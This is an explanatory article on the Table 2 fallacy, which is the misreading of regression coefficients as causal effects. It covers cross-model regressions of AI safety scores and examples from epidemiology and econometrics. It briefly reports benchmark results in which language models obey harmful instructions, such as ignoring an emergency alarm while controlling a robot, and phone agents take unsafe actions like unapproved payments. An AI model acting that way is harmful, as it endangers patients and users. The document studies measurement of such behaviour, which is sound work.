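# The Table 2 fallacy in regressions of AI safety scores across models

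## What a regression across AI models measures

The Table 2 fallacy is the mistake of reading every coefficient in a regression table as the effect of changing that one variable. The epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named it after the table where medical papers usually report such coefficients. AI safety researchers can make this mistake when they score many models on safety or misuse, regress the scores on choices developers made in building each model, and read each coefficient as a forecast of how the score would change if a developer changed that one choice.

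### The dataset

In a cross-model regression, each data point is one AI model. The outcome is the model's score on some test. The covariates are the variables on the right-hand side of the regression, such as parameter count, data mix, preference tuning, release date and developer.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, built a dataset of this kind. They put 72 language models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient room and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, for example to ignore a sounding emergency alarm. Their outcome is the violation rate, the share of harmful instructions to which a model gave a response that another model, GPT-5.4, judged to be a violation. The rates ran from 6.3% to 98.1%. Parameter counts, where known, ran from 0.6 billion to 685 billion, and release dates from January 2024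 to April 2026. The dataset also records whether each model is proprietary or open-weight (free for anyone to download) and which family it belongs to, where a family is a group of models from one developer that share much of their training recipe.

The outcome in a cross-model regression is a safety score, which depends on the test used. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports an experiment on 13 open models that paired the prompts from each of five popular safety benchmarks with the scoring method from each, giving 25 combinations. Changing the scoring method moved the results more than changing the prompts did, and models in the middle of the ranking shifted places considerably from one benchmark to another. A coefficient from such a regression therefore describes a score under one particular protocol.

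A model's data mix is harder to find than its size or date because many developers publish little about it. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 92 open models and recorded how much of each one's training text came from the web, code, books, reference works and academic papers. As a stand-in for missing figures, the researchers also had each model write text from an empty prompt and sorted the output into the same categories. For web text, this stand-in had a correlation of 0.92 with the documented share.

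Preference tuning means training a model on judgments of which responses are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO is now a standard alternative for open-weight models, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), so a column headed "preference tuning" may cover both methods. Preference tuning is only part of the training that follows the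 initial training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### What a coefficient is

A linear regression writes the expected score as a weighted sum of the covariates. With three of them, for model $i$:

$$\text{violation rate}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{size}_i + \beta_2\,\text{tuned}_i + \beta_3\,\text{date}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

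Here "tuned" is 1 for a model with preference tuning and 0 for one without, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the covariates leave unexplained. Each $\beta$ after the first is the expected difference in violation rate between models that differ by one unit in that covariate and agree on the others. For preference tuning:

$$\beta_2 = E[\text{rate} \mid \text{tuned}=1,\ \text{size}=s,\ \text{date}=d] - E[\text{rate} \mid \text{tuned}=0,\ \text{size}=s,\ \text{date}=d]$$

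The coefficient compares groups of models. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2023), in *On the uses and abuses of regression models*, define it the same way for people, as the difference in average outcome between individuals whose values on a predictor differ by one unit. This definition does not involve changing any individual's value.

Four invented models make the arithmetic visible.

| Model | Parameters | Preference tuning | Release year | Violation rate |
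|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | no | 2024 | 80% |
| B | 10 billion | no | 2024 | 70% |
| C | 10 billion | yes | 2025 | 50% |
| D | 100 billion | yes | 2025 | 40% |

The tuned models average 45% and the untuned ones 75%, a gap of 30 points, but the tuned models are also larger. A regression on size and tuning gives coefficients of −10 points for each tenfold increase in parameters and −20 points for tuning. The tuning coefficient equals the gap between B and C, the two models of equal size. The two coefficients are mutually adjusted, meaning that they come from one regression and each is computed with the other covariate held fixed.

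Real datasets rarely contain such neat pairs, so the regression assumes that scores change linearly with size and that tuning makes the same 20-point difference at every size. If tuning had a larger effect on large models than on small ones, a single tuning coefficient would blend the two effects unless the analyst added an interaction term between tuning and size.

Nakao and Takemoto's regression covers 45 open-weight models. Its covariates are the logarithm of parameter count and the release date, both measured in standard deviations. It also allows each model family its own baseline, but the estimated baselines practically did not vary. Among models released on the same date, those one standard deviation larger had violation rates 10.5 percentage points lower. Among models of the same size, those released one standard deviation later had rates 13.0 points lower.

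Developer names have no units, so a regression represents them with yes-or-no covariates, and each developer's coefficient is its difference from a reference group. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) ran a regression on 809 models with a yes-or-no covariate for each major developer and for each of three release periods, using small developers as the reference group. The outcome was the score on MMLU-Pro, a capability test, on a log-odds scale. Among models from the same period and developer group, ten times the training compute was associated with log-odds 0.79 higher, which is the difference between a score of 50% and one of about 69%.

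The phrase "held fixed" causes much of the confusion because it suggests an experimental intervention. In a regression, the analyst only compares AI models that already have the same value of a covariate, or extrapolates to what such models would look like. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) notes that researchers often read a coefficient as an effect with the other variables fixed, and that this reading is not valid in general.

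### Three uses of the same table

Whether the Table 2 fallacy matters depends on what the reader wants to learn from the table. In *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) divide data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which means predicting what would have happened if the world had been different.

A descriptive analysis summarizes the models that exist. Nakao and Takemoto found a median violation rate of 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. A hospital choosing among those models can use these figures without knowing why the two groups differ.

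Prediction means estimating the score of a model that nobody has tested yet. Nakao and Takemoto's regression gives an expected rate of 69.2% for an open-weight model of average size and date, so a model one standard deviation larger and one standard deviation newer should have a rate near 69.2 − 10.5 − 13.0 = 45.7%. Liu and colleagues also aimed to predict scores, and adding architecture and data mix to size and token count improved their forecasts of benchmark scores by 3 to 28% in relative terms. A covariate can predict scores very well without causing them. For example, a developer's name may be a very good predictor of safety scores, even though renaming the company would not make its models safer.

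A developer deciding whether to add preference tuning needs a counterfactual answer, and only this use requires interpreting the coefficient causally. In a medical example from Hernán and colleagues, an earlier hospital stay helps predict which heart-failure patients will die, but nobody would try to save lives by no longer admitting people to hospital.

Accurate predictions do not show that a regression's coefficients are causal effects. An analyst can check a prediction by scoring new models when they appear. Scoring more models in this way cannot show whether a coefficient is an effect, because the data never contain the version of a model that its developer did not build. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that a correctly estimated causal effect may not be a useful predictor for individual cases.

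### The effect of a training choice

The effect of a training choice is the difference between the score of a training recipe with the change and the score of the same recipe without it. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, a paper that sorts the ways in which such research can go wrong, write this as

$$\tau = E[y(a) \mid \psi] - E[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

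where $\psi$ is the recipe (architecture, data, optimizer and everything else the developer controls), $a$ is the change, $\varnothing$ means no change, and $y$ is the score. The expectation averages over the randomness that remains between training runs. Put next to the formula for $\beta_2$, the difference is plain. The coefficient compares models from different recipes that match on a few recorded columns, whereas the effect compares one recipe with itself.

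The direct way to measure $\tau$ is to train the model both ways. Researchers do this for small models, but it is too expensive for large ones. König and colleagues put the hardware for a frontier language model at tens of thousands of GPUs, and testing ten choices separately would take at least eleven training runs, before any repeats to average out chance. Liu and colleagues call changing one choice at a time rigorous but demanding in compute and development time, and say this is why they used models that others had already trained. Nakao and Takemoto covered 72 models without training any, by collecting 19,440 responses to harmful instructions, but they could not choose which recipe each model got.

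### Causal diagrams and what to adjust for

To get from $\beta$ to $\tau$ without new training runs, an analyst has to make assumptions about how the columns got their values. A causal diagram shows those assumptions as arrows from each variable to the variables it may directly affect. An arrow from preference tuning to violation rate means that tuning may change the rate. Schomaker (2020) points out in *Regression and Causality* that leaving an arrow out is the stronger claim, because it asserts that there is no direct effect.

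Two variables can be associated in a dataset for several reasons. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) describes three patterns of arrows that make up any causal diagram.

A **confounder** is a common cause of a covariate and the outcome, and it links them even where neither affects the other. König and colleagues give calendar time as an example. Newer models have both newer architectures and training data that looks more like the benchmarks, so a new architecture can appear to raise scores when the training data raised them. In the invented table above, release year could be a confounder. Both tuned models date from 2025, and if developers also began to filter harmful text out of their training data that year, tuning might have contributed nothing to the 20-point gap. Holding a confounder fixed removes the link it creates.

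A **mediator** is a variable through which one variable affects another. Suppose larger models refuse more disguised harmful requests because they are better at recognizing them. Recognition is then a mediator between size and violation rate. The total effect of size is its effect on the violation rate through every path. The direct effect is the part that remains when specified mediators, here recognition, are held fixed. Including a test score for recognition in the regression removes the path through recognition from the size coefficient, which is a mistake if the developer wants to know the total effect of size.

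A **collider** is a variable with two or more causes. Adjusting for it, or otherwise holding it fixed, can create a misleading association between those causes. Suppose a company releases a model only if it is either very capable or very safe. Capability and safety might be unrelated among all the models it trains, but any released model that is not very capable must be very safe, so the two appear to trade off among released models. This can happen even if the analyst doesn't include release as a variable in the regression, because a dataset of released models already holds it fixed.

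These patterns determine the adjustment set, the covariates that must be held fixed to estimate one particular effect without bias. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) states that, for a total effect, the set must block every confounding path, leave every causal path open, and open no path through a collider. Suppose that preference tuning is the primary exposure, the one covariate whose effect the regression was designed to estimate. Suppose also that release date and size each influence both whether a developer tunes a model and how often the model violates, and that no other variable influences both. The adjustment set is then release date and size.

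An effect is identified if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would be enough to compute it. In this example, the effect of tuning is identified if the data include date and size, with both tuned and untuned models at each combination of the two. It stops being identified if some unrecorded practice, such as filtering the training data, affects both tuning and safety. A thousand more rows would then give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In the invented table, the effect is not identified for a different reason. The table includes release year but has no untuned model from 2025 and no tuned one from 2024, so tuned and untuned models can't be compared within either year.

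If size is the exposure in the same diagram, release date still belongs in the adjustment set because it influences both size and violation rate. Preference tuning must be left out because the diagram has an arrow from size to tuning, which makes tuning a mediator. Holding it fixed would remove part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure. The regression used to estimate the effect of tuning is therefore the wrong one for the total effect of size, even though its output includes a coefficient for size. Arnold and colleagues give the general rule that a different exposure usually needs a different regression.

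## The Table 2 fallacy in epidemiology and econometrics

The fallacy's name refers to a convention in medical papers, where Table 1 describes the people in the study and Table 2 gives the results of the main regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, give the example of researchers who study whether aspirin affects the risk of stroke, adjusting for age and sex. Table 2 would then list a figure each for aspirin, age and sex, all from the same regression. This layout encourages readers to interpret all three in the same way.

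Their published example is a study by Madsen and colleagues (2011) of whether violence at work leads people to start taking psychiatric drugs. Hazard ratios compare how quickly different groups reach an outcome, and the study's Table 2 lists them for violence and also for gender, age, cohabitation, education and income. Nothing in the text indicates that the ratio for gender might mean something different from the ratio for violence.

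The fallacy arises partly from the form of the regression equation. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a set of teaching notes on the website of DAGitty, a program for analyzing causal diagrams, points out that an analyst chooses the covariates with one exposure in mind, but the equation treats every covariate alike. The reader therefore can't tell from the printed coefficients which one the analyst designed the regression to estimate.

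### HIV, smoking, age and stroke

Westreich and Greenland work through a hypothetical study of whether HIV infection changes a person's ten-year risk of stroke. In their first causal diagram, age affects smoking, HIV infection and stroke. Smoking affects HIV infection and stroke, and HIV infection affects stroke. The arrows into HIV infection represent the possibility that age and smoking weaken the immune system and make infection more likely.

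Age and smoking are therefore confounders of the effect of HIV, and the analyst adjusts for both:

$$\log \text{odds(stroke)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{HIV} + \beta_2\,\text{smoking} + \beta_3\,\text{age}$$

If the diagram is right, all three coefficients are causal effects, but not of the same type. The HIV coefficient is a total effect, since the regression includes nothing that lies between HIV and stroke. The smoking coefficient is only a direct effect. The regression holds HIV status fixed, so this coefficient leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. The age coefficient is also a direct effect, and it leaves out any effect of age on stroke that passes through smoking or HIV.

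The diagram for preference tuning in the previous section has the same shape, with release date in place of age, size in place of smoking, tuning in place of HIV, and the violation rate in place of stroke.

In an invented linear version of this example, a continuous measure of stroke risk replaces the log odds, HIV is also continuous, and one more unit of a cause directly adds one unit to each variable it points to. One more unit of smoking then adds 1 to stroke risk directly and 1 through HIV, for a total effect of 2. One more unit of age adds 1 directly, 1 through HIV and 2 through smoking, for a total effect of 4. The regression gives all three variables a coefficient of 1, so a reader who took the coefficients as total effects would conclude that age, smoking and HIV matter equally.

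The second diagram adds an unrecorded variable U that affects both smoking and stroke. Westreich and Greenland don't specify what U is, but it could be chronic stress, if stress makes people smoke more and also damages their arteries. Adding U doesn't bias the HIV coefficient, because U is connected to HIV only through smoking, and the regression already adjusts for smoking.

The smoking coefficient is confounded because U is a common cause of smoking and stroke. Heavy smokers have more strokes partly because they are more stressed, and the regression attributes those strokes to smoking.

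The age coefficient is also biased, which is harder to see because U is unrelated to age in the population. Smoking is a collider because both age and U affect it. Older people smoke more in this diagram, so a 30-year-old who smokes as much as a 60-year-old smokes a lot for their age, and stress is a likely reason. So among people who smoke equally, the younger ones are more stressed on average. Their stress raises their risk of stroke, which makes age look less harmful than it is.

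The linear version gives exact figures for this too. Suppose U also acts with a strength of 1 and has the same variance as the random part of smoking.

| Variable | Total effect | Direct effect | Coefficient without U (first diagram) | Coefficient with U unrecorded (second diagram) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Age | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A person who smokes one unit more than their age would predict has, on average, half a unit more of U. Because the regression omits U, it adds the effect of that half unit to the smoking coefficient and subtracts it from the age coefficient. If U affected stroke three times as strongly, the age coefficient would be −0.5 and growing older would appear to prevent strokes, but the HIV coefficient would still be 1.

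If the analyst dropped smoking from the regression, smoking and U would confound the effect of HIV. The analyst therefore has to adjust for smoking to estimate that effect, even though the adjustment biases the age coefficient. Recording U and adding it to the regression would correct the estimates of the direct effects of smoking and age, but it would barely change the HIV coefficient, so an analyst interested only in HIV has no reason to look for U.

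Even a correct estimate of a direct effect may be of little practical use. The direct effect of age describes what would happen if someone kept people's smoking and HIV status constant as they aged. Westreich and Greenland note that keeping smoking constant would be unethical for smokers, who should be encouraged to cut down, and that keeping HIV status constant would be infeasible for some people without HIV, who will go on taking risks.

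Interaction terms have all of these problems too. Suppose the analyst adds the product of HIV and smoking, with coefficient β₄, to let the effect of HIV differ between smokers and nonsmokers. Under the first diagram, β₄ is the amount by which smoking one more pack a day changes the effect of HIV. Under the second, β₁ is still the effect of HIV among nonsmokers of the reference age, and β₁ + β₄ is still its effect among pack-a-day smokers of that age. But the difference between the two groups may come from U, in which case persuading people to stop smoking might not change the effect of HIV.

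### Preeclampsia and preterm birth

Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, measured how much the choice of regression matters in real data. They used hospital and birth records for 2,963,888 single births in California between 2007 and 2012. The primary exposure was preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure, and the outcome was preterm birth (before 37 weeks). Of the women with preeclampsia, 30.5% gave birth preterm, compared with 6.3% of the others.

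Their first regression estimated the effect of preeclampsia, adjusting for an earlier preterm birth, alcohol abuse and the mother's education. They then estimated the effect of each of these covariates in a separate regression, with an adjustment set chosen for that covariate. Every regression also adjusted for the mother's age, race, weight and smoking. The results are risk ratios, so a value of 2 means the risk doubles.

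| Variable | Regression designed for preeclampsia | Regression designed for that variable |
|---|---|---|
| Preeclampsia | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Earlier preterm birth | 3.56 | 3.91 |
| Alcohol abuse | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| Less than 12 years of education | 1.12 | 1.13 |

The figure for an earlier preterm birth rose by 10%. Bandoli and colleagues assumed a causal diagram in which an earlier preterm birth makes preeclampsia more likely, so preeclampsia is a mediator. The first regression held preeclampsia fixed and gave only a direct effect. Because the data covered almost three million births, the 95% confidence interval for that direct effect was narrow, from 3.47 to 3.66, and the total effect lay well outside it.

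The first estimate for alcohol abuse had two biases in opposite directions. Removing the mediator, preeclampsia, raised the risk ratio from 1.49 to 1.61. But in the researchers' diagram, drug abuse is a common cause of alcohol abuse and preterm birth, much like U in the stroke example, and adjusting for it lowered the ratio to 1.15. The estimated increase in risk therefore fell from 49% to 15%, so someone using the first table to plan a program against alcohol abuse in pregnancy would have greatly overestimated its benefit. The preeclampsia estimate didn't need the adjustment for drug abuse, because in the diagram drug abuse affects preeclampsia only through alcohol abuse.

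The coefficient on education barely changed. The diagram has no arrow from education to preeclampsia, so education's coefficient in the first regression was already a total effect. The raw data fit that assumption, as 23.9% of mothers had less than 12 years of education both with and without preeclampsia.

These corrected figures depend on the diagram, whose weaknesses Bandoli and colleagues acknowledge. They call it a strong and perhaps unlikely assumption that drug abuse affects preeclampsia only through alcohol. An earlier preterm birth may have resulted from preeclampsia in that pregnancy, which could share causes with preeclampsia in the current one. The records also omit when doctors diagnosed preeclampsia, and women diagnosed after 37 weeks could no longer give birth early. So 3.91 and 1.15 may not be the true effects either. The comparison still shows that readers of the first table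 would have seen four similar-looking numbers that required different assumptions and measured different things.

### Smoking and deaths from COVID-19

A more consequential case came early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The OpenSAFELY Collaborative analyzed the medical records of 17,278,392 adults in England, about 40% of the country's adults according to Johns Hopkins' summary of the study, *OpenSAFELY*. The collaborative put many possible risk factors for death from COVID-19, including age, smoking and existing illnesses, into one regression. Current smokers had a lower estimated risk than former smokers or people who had never smoked.

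Van Cauwenberg, De Paepe and Poppe (2023), in *Lost without a cause*, offer a causal diagram that could explain this result. The regression adjusted for chronic respiratory disease. Smoking causes this disease, which makes death from COVID-19 more likely, so the adjustment excluded that pathway from the estimated effect of smoking.

Adjusting for a collider can make smoking look protective even if all its effects are harmful, whereas removing a harmful path would only make it look less dangerous. Van Cauwenberg and colleagues suggest that genes or air pollution may raise both the risk of respiratory disease and the risk of dying from COVID-19. Respiratory disease is then a collider between smoking and these unrecorded causes. Among patients with the disease, smokers may have it because they smoke, while nonsmokers are more likely to have it because of their genes or the air they breathe.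 If those causes also make COVID-19 deadlier, the nonsmokers will die more often, and smoking will appear to help.

In May 2020, before the study's final publication, Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards wrote in *Response to Goldeacre et al. (OpenSAFELY Collaborative)* that reading all the ratios in its Table 2 as causal would be a classic Table 2 fallacy. They acknowledged that the study mostly used the term "risk factors" and did not openly claim to estimate causal effects. But the preprint also described "a slight protective effect" in current smokers, and people on Twitter were already writing that smoking was protective. Van Cauwenberg and colleagues say that policies were later based on such readings and may have put vulnerable people at greater risk, though they do not name any of these policies.

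*Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)* defended the analysis as descriptive work, delivered within weeks, that others could use to plan causal studies. This defence has some merit. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, 2026), a review of studies that report many adjusted associations at once, also says such studies were valuable in the first months of COVID-19, because so little was known about who was at risk.

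Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards had pointed out a weakness in the description defense in their comment, which is that it is unclear what an association adjusted for many other factors describes. A health service that wants to know whether smokers are dying more often needs the death rate among smokers, rather than a comparison of smokers with nonsmokers who have the same illnesses. The protective reading did not last, and by 2021 the public health researcher Laverty was calling the idea that smoking protects against COVID-19 "always an improbable one".

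### Control variables in econometrics

Economists and management researchers call covariates other than the primary exposure control variables, or controls, and they call the problem with U endogeneity. A covariate is endogenous if it is correlated with the regression's error term, which contains the unrecorded causes of the outcome. In *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Causal Regression Analysis*, Hünermund and Louw (2020) argue that an endogenous control can still adjust for confounding as long as nobody interprets its coefficient, although students often learn that an endogenous covariate spoils a regression.

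Hünermund and Louw demonstrate this with simulated data, where the true effects are known. Each simulation has 10,000 cases, and every arrow has a strength of 1. In one, which matches the second stroke diagram without age, a control Z affects both the exposure X and the outcome, and a hidden variable affects both Z and the outcome. The regression gave 0.993 for X, which is correct apart from chance, and 1.503 for Z, whose direct effect is 1 and whose total effect is 2. When they changed the hidden variable's effect on the outcome to −3, the coefficient of Z became −0.518, so Z appeared to lower the outcome even though it raises it.

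In another simulation, Z affects the outcome only through X, so Z's direct effect is 0 and its total effect is 1. Z also shares a hidden cause with another variable, W, which affects the outcome. Regressing the outcome on X and Z gave coefficients of 1.017 for X and 0.499 for Z. Z's coefficient reflects part of W's effect, because Z and W are correlated, and it matches neither Z's direct effect nor its total effect. Adding W to the regression lowered Z's coefficient to −0.019, close to its direct effect of 0.

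Adjusting for W alone would also have been enough to estimate the effect of X. Hünermund and Louw prefer controls like Z because researchers often know how people came to receive a treatment but rarely know everything that affects the outcome.

Their main example is a study of a research training program for young doctors at the US National Institutes of Health. Azoulay and colleagues (2021) estimated that doctors who took part were twice as likely as rejected applicants to go on to a research career. They adjusted for what the program's interviewers could see, such as earlier publications, honors and medical school. If the interviewers had no other way to judge research potential, this adjustment is enough to estimate the program's effect.

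Talented students both publish more and become researchers more often, so a coefficient on earlier publications would combine the effect of publishing early with the effect of talent. Azoulay and colleagues didn't report this coefficient, but a standard regression table would have included it.

Research on patents provides an example in which the two kinds of estimate conflicted. He and Tian (2013) studied whether attention from stock-market analysts affects how many patents a company obtains. They used designs intended to isolate a causal effect and found a negative one, perhaps because analysts push managers toward short-term results. Two later groups, studying other questions, included analyst coverage as a control and found positive coefficients. Hünermund and Louw argue that these coefficients should not count as evidence against He and Tian. The coefficients do not show that He and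 Tian were right, either. The later researchers had not chosen their covariates to estimate the effect of analysts, and companies that attract analysts probably differ from others in many ways that help them get patents.

### Party systems and vote choice

Keele, Stevenson and Elwert (2019) make the corresponding argument for political science in *The causal interpretation of estimated associations in regression models*. In one of their examples, the outcome is the number of parties that win substantial support in a legislative district. The primary exposure is district magnitude, the number of seats at stake in the district. The four other covariates are whether the system allocates extra seats at a higher level, how many social divisions the society has, the rules for presidential elections, and the number of parties competing for the presidency.

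Under the diagram drawn from the literature, only the coefficient for district magnitude is a total effect, and the coefficient for higher-level seats is a direct effect. The other three are not causal effects, because the regression leaves confounding paths open. For example, the regression must include social divisions to estimate the effect of district magnitude correctly, but the coefficient for social divisions has no causal meaning.

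Keele and colleagues reject the inference, which researchers sometimes make, that a coefficient is trustworthy because it has the expected sign in study after study. If every study has the same hidden confounder, the coefficient will be stable but wrong.

Their other example shows that more than one coefficient in a regression can sometimes be interpreted. They consider a regression of vote choice on party identification, views of the candidates' qualities, positions on issues, views of the economy, demographics, and the actual state of the economy. In their diagram, the coefficients for candidates, issues and views of the economy are all total effects, because party identification influences all three and adjusting for it blocks the paths that would otherwise confound them.

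The result assumes that party identification shapes people's views on issues and the economy, and that those views never change their party identification. Many political scientists dispute this assumption. If a recession can turn a Republican into a Democrat, then party identification is partly a mediator, and the coefficient for views of the economy is no longer a total effect. According to DAGitty, usually at most one coefficient in a regression is a total causal effect. The voting example is an exception only if its diagram is correct.

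### How common the practice is

Hünermund and Louw read every regression paper that two leading management journals published from 2015 to 2020. In the *Strategic Management Journal*, 233 of 497 papers interpreted the coefficients of their controls, as did 131 of 275 in *Organization Science*. Both shares are just under half, close to the 48% that an earlier review found in three journals for 2007.

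These counts probably overstate how common the fallacy is. They include papers that only said a control was "positively related" to performance, which is a correct description of a coefficient if nobody draws a causal conclusion from it. Keele and colleagues applied a stricter standard to a much smaller sample, one 2017 issue of the *American Political Science Review*. Six of its articles used data to make causal claims, and three of those interpreted several coefficients causally without an argument for each.

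Westreich and Greenland's paper gives no comparable count for epidemiology, but the fallacy seems to have persisted since its publication. Van Cauwenberg and colleagues call it very common in health promotion research and include their own earlier papers among the examples. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo cite a review that found it common in oral health research as well.

By contrast, several methodological guides told management researchers to treat controls as equal in importance to the main variables and to predict the sign of each control's coefficient in advance. Researchers still debate whether to print these coefficients at all. *The Case for Reporting Control Variable Coefficients* (2026) argues that printing them makes research more transparent.

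### When every coefficient is a total effect

Every coefficient in a linear regression is a total effect if the regression has the right form, with no curves or interactions left out, and two conditions hold. First, no covariate affects another covariate, even indirectly. Second, no unrecorded variable affects both a covariate and the outcome, unless the other covariates block the path. The second condition also rules out the collider problem that biased the age coefficient.

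The covariates may still be correlated. Suppose two of them share a cause that affects the outcome only through them, and neither affects the other. Adjusting for each then removes the confounding of the other's effect, so both coefficients are total effects.

An earlier version of the paper by Arnold and colleagues, *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention* (2019), calls the circumstances in which a regression gives the total effects of its other covariates "extremely restrictive". One reason is that analysts usually include a covariate because they think it affects the exposure, which can prevent its coefficient from being a total effect. For example, analysts adjust for smoking because they think it affects HIV infection. If it does, and HIV affects stroke, then HIV is a mediator for smoking, and the smoking coefficient can't be a total effect. The coefficient might be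 a total effect if smoking had no effect on HIV and no cause in common with it, but then the analyst would not have needed to adjust for smoking.

The number of assumptions also grows quickly, since three covariates form three pairs and ten form 45. For each pair, the analyst has to argue that neither variable affects the other in a way that matters for the outcome. In the stroke example, this assumption fails for all three pairs. The analyst must also rule out hidden confounding for every covariate, whereas estimating one effect requires ruling it out only for the primary exposure.

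Hünermund and Louw describe the requirement about hidden causes as accounting for every influence on the outcome, or at least every influence related to the covariates. Meeting that requirement would still not be enough for the coefficients to estimate total effects. In their most favorable simulation, any hidden variables affect the outcome only through the covariates, and the coefficients for X and Z are 1.001 and 1.004. They correctly say that both have a causal interpretation. But Z also affects X in that simulation, so its total effect is 2, and 1.004 estimates only its direct effect.

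The usual remedy is to run a different regression for each exposure. This works in the first stroke diagram, where leaving out HIV gives the total effect of smoking, and leaving out both HIV and smoking gives the total effect of age. In the second diagram, the smoking regression must also adjust for U, and without U no set of recorded covariates gives the total effect of smoking.

An experiment can meet both conditions by design. If a researcher randomizes each factor independently, no factor can influence another and no hidden variable can influence any of them. Each coefficient then estimates a total effect, averaged over the settings of the other factors. Developers did not choose the sizes, training data and tuning of released AI models this way, so a cross-model regression needs a causal argument for each coefficient interpreted as an effect.

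## When one training choice works through another

When model size influences preference tuning, as in the earlier causal diagram, a regression that holds tuning fixed excludes the part of size's effect that works through tuning from the size coefficient. This omission can reverse the coefficient's sign.

### Size and tuning in an invented example

Let $S$ be the logarithm of a model's size and $P$ the amount of preference tuning it received, both in standard deviations from the average. Let $Y$ be the violation rate, in percentage points above or below the average. In this invented example, two equations produce the data:

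$$P = 0.5\,S + \varepsilon_P$$

$$Y = 3\,S - 10\,P + \varepsilon_Y$$

A model one standard deviation larger than another gets, on average, half a standard deviation more tuning. If the two models had the same tuning, the larger one would have a violation rate 3 points higher, because it is better able to carry out harmful requests. Each extra standard deviation of tuning lowers the rate by 10 points. The noise terms $\varepsilon_P$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are unrelated to size and to each other, so there are no hidden common causes.

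A regression on both covariates has the same form as the equation for $Y$, so with enough data it gives +3 for size and −10 for tuning. To see what a regression on size alone gives, replace $P$ with its own equation:

$$Y = 3\,S - 10\,(0.5\,S + \varepsilon_P) + \varepsilon_Y = -2\,S - 10\,\varepsilon_P + \varepsilon_Y$$

The noise is unrelated to size, so the size coefficient is the total effect of size, 3 + (0.5 × −10) = −2.

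An analyst has only the data, not the equations, but gets the same answers from the covariances. These are −2 for size and violation rate, 0.5 for size and tuning, and −10 + (3 × 0.5) = −8.5 for tuning and violation rate. Cinelli and colleagues give the standard formula for a coefficient adjusted for one other covariate, which here becomes

$$\beta_{S \mid P} = \frac{\sigma_{YS} - \sigma_{SP}\,\sigma_{YP}}{1 - \sigma_{SP}^2} = \frac{-2 - (0.5 \times -8.5)}{1 - 0.25} = \frac{2.25}{0.75} = 3$$

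| Covariates in the regression | Size coefficient | Tuning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Size and tuning | +3 (direct effect) | −10 (total effect) |
| Size only | −2 (total effect) | – |
| Tuning only | – | −8.5 (confounded by size) |

The regression on both size and tuning is the right one for estimating tuning's effect, because leaving out size would make tuning look less effective than it is. Under the usual tuning practice, building larger models lowers the violation rate, but anyone who read the regression's size coefficient as a total effect would conclude that it raises the rate.

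Phone-use agents, models that operate a smartphone for a user, provide some evidence that more able models can do more harm. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them at 684 moments when the next tap could be harmful, for example by paying for a subscription without asking. AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action 9.5% of the time, so it looked 90.5% harmless. But it took the safe action only 19.0% of the time and did nothing useful in the other 71.5% of cases. GELab-Zero 4B, which completed far more ordinary phone tasks, took the unsafe action 41.5% of the time. It is also the smaller of the two, so this evidence concerns ability rather than parameter count.

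### Which developer needs which number

Suppose a developer has a model with a violation rate of 50% and plans one that is a standard deviation larger. If the new model gets the usual amount of tuning for its size, tuning rises by half a standard deviation. The violation rate rises by 3 points because the new model is more capable and falls by 5 because of the extra tuning, ending at 48%. This developer needs the total effect of size, which is −2 points.

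Another developer has already spent its budget for human feedback and will give the larger model the same tuning as the old one. It needs the direct effect, +3, because its violation rate will rise to 53%. A developer that can choose the amount of tuning needs both coefficients from the larger regression, which imply that 0.3 standard deviations of extra tuning would cancel the 3-point increase.

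Cinelli and colleagues write the two effects with the symbol "do", which means that someone sets a variable instead of merely observing it:

$$\text{total effect} = E[Y \mid do(S = s+1)] - E[Y \mid do(S = s)]$$

$$\text{direct effect} = E[Y \mid do(S = s+1),\, do(P = p)] - E[Y \mid do(S = s),\, do(P = p)]$$

For the total effect, someone sets size and tuning follows as it normally would. For the direct effect, someone sets both.

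A causal diagram can include human decisions, so a benefit that comes from a developer's decision to tune more counts as an effect of size if size influences that decision. If larger budgets instead lead developers to both train larger models and tune them more, the −2 is not an effect of size.

The total effect also changes if developers change how much more tuning they give larger models. If they add $a$ standard deviations of tuning for each standard deviation of size, the total effect is $3 - 10a$. This is −2 when $a = 0.5$, but it would be +1 if $a$ fell to 0.2. A total effect estimated from one year's models may therefore be wrong for the next year's, even if size and tuning still affect the violation rate in the same way.

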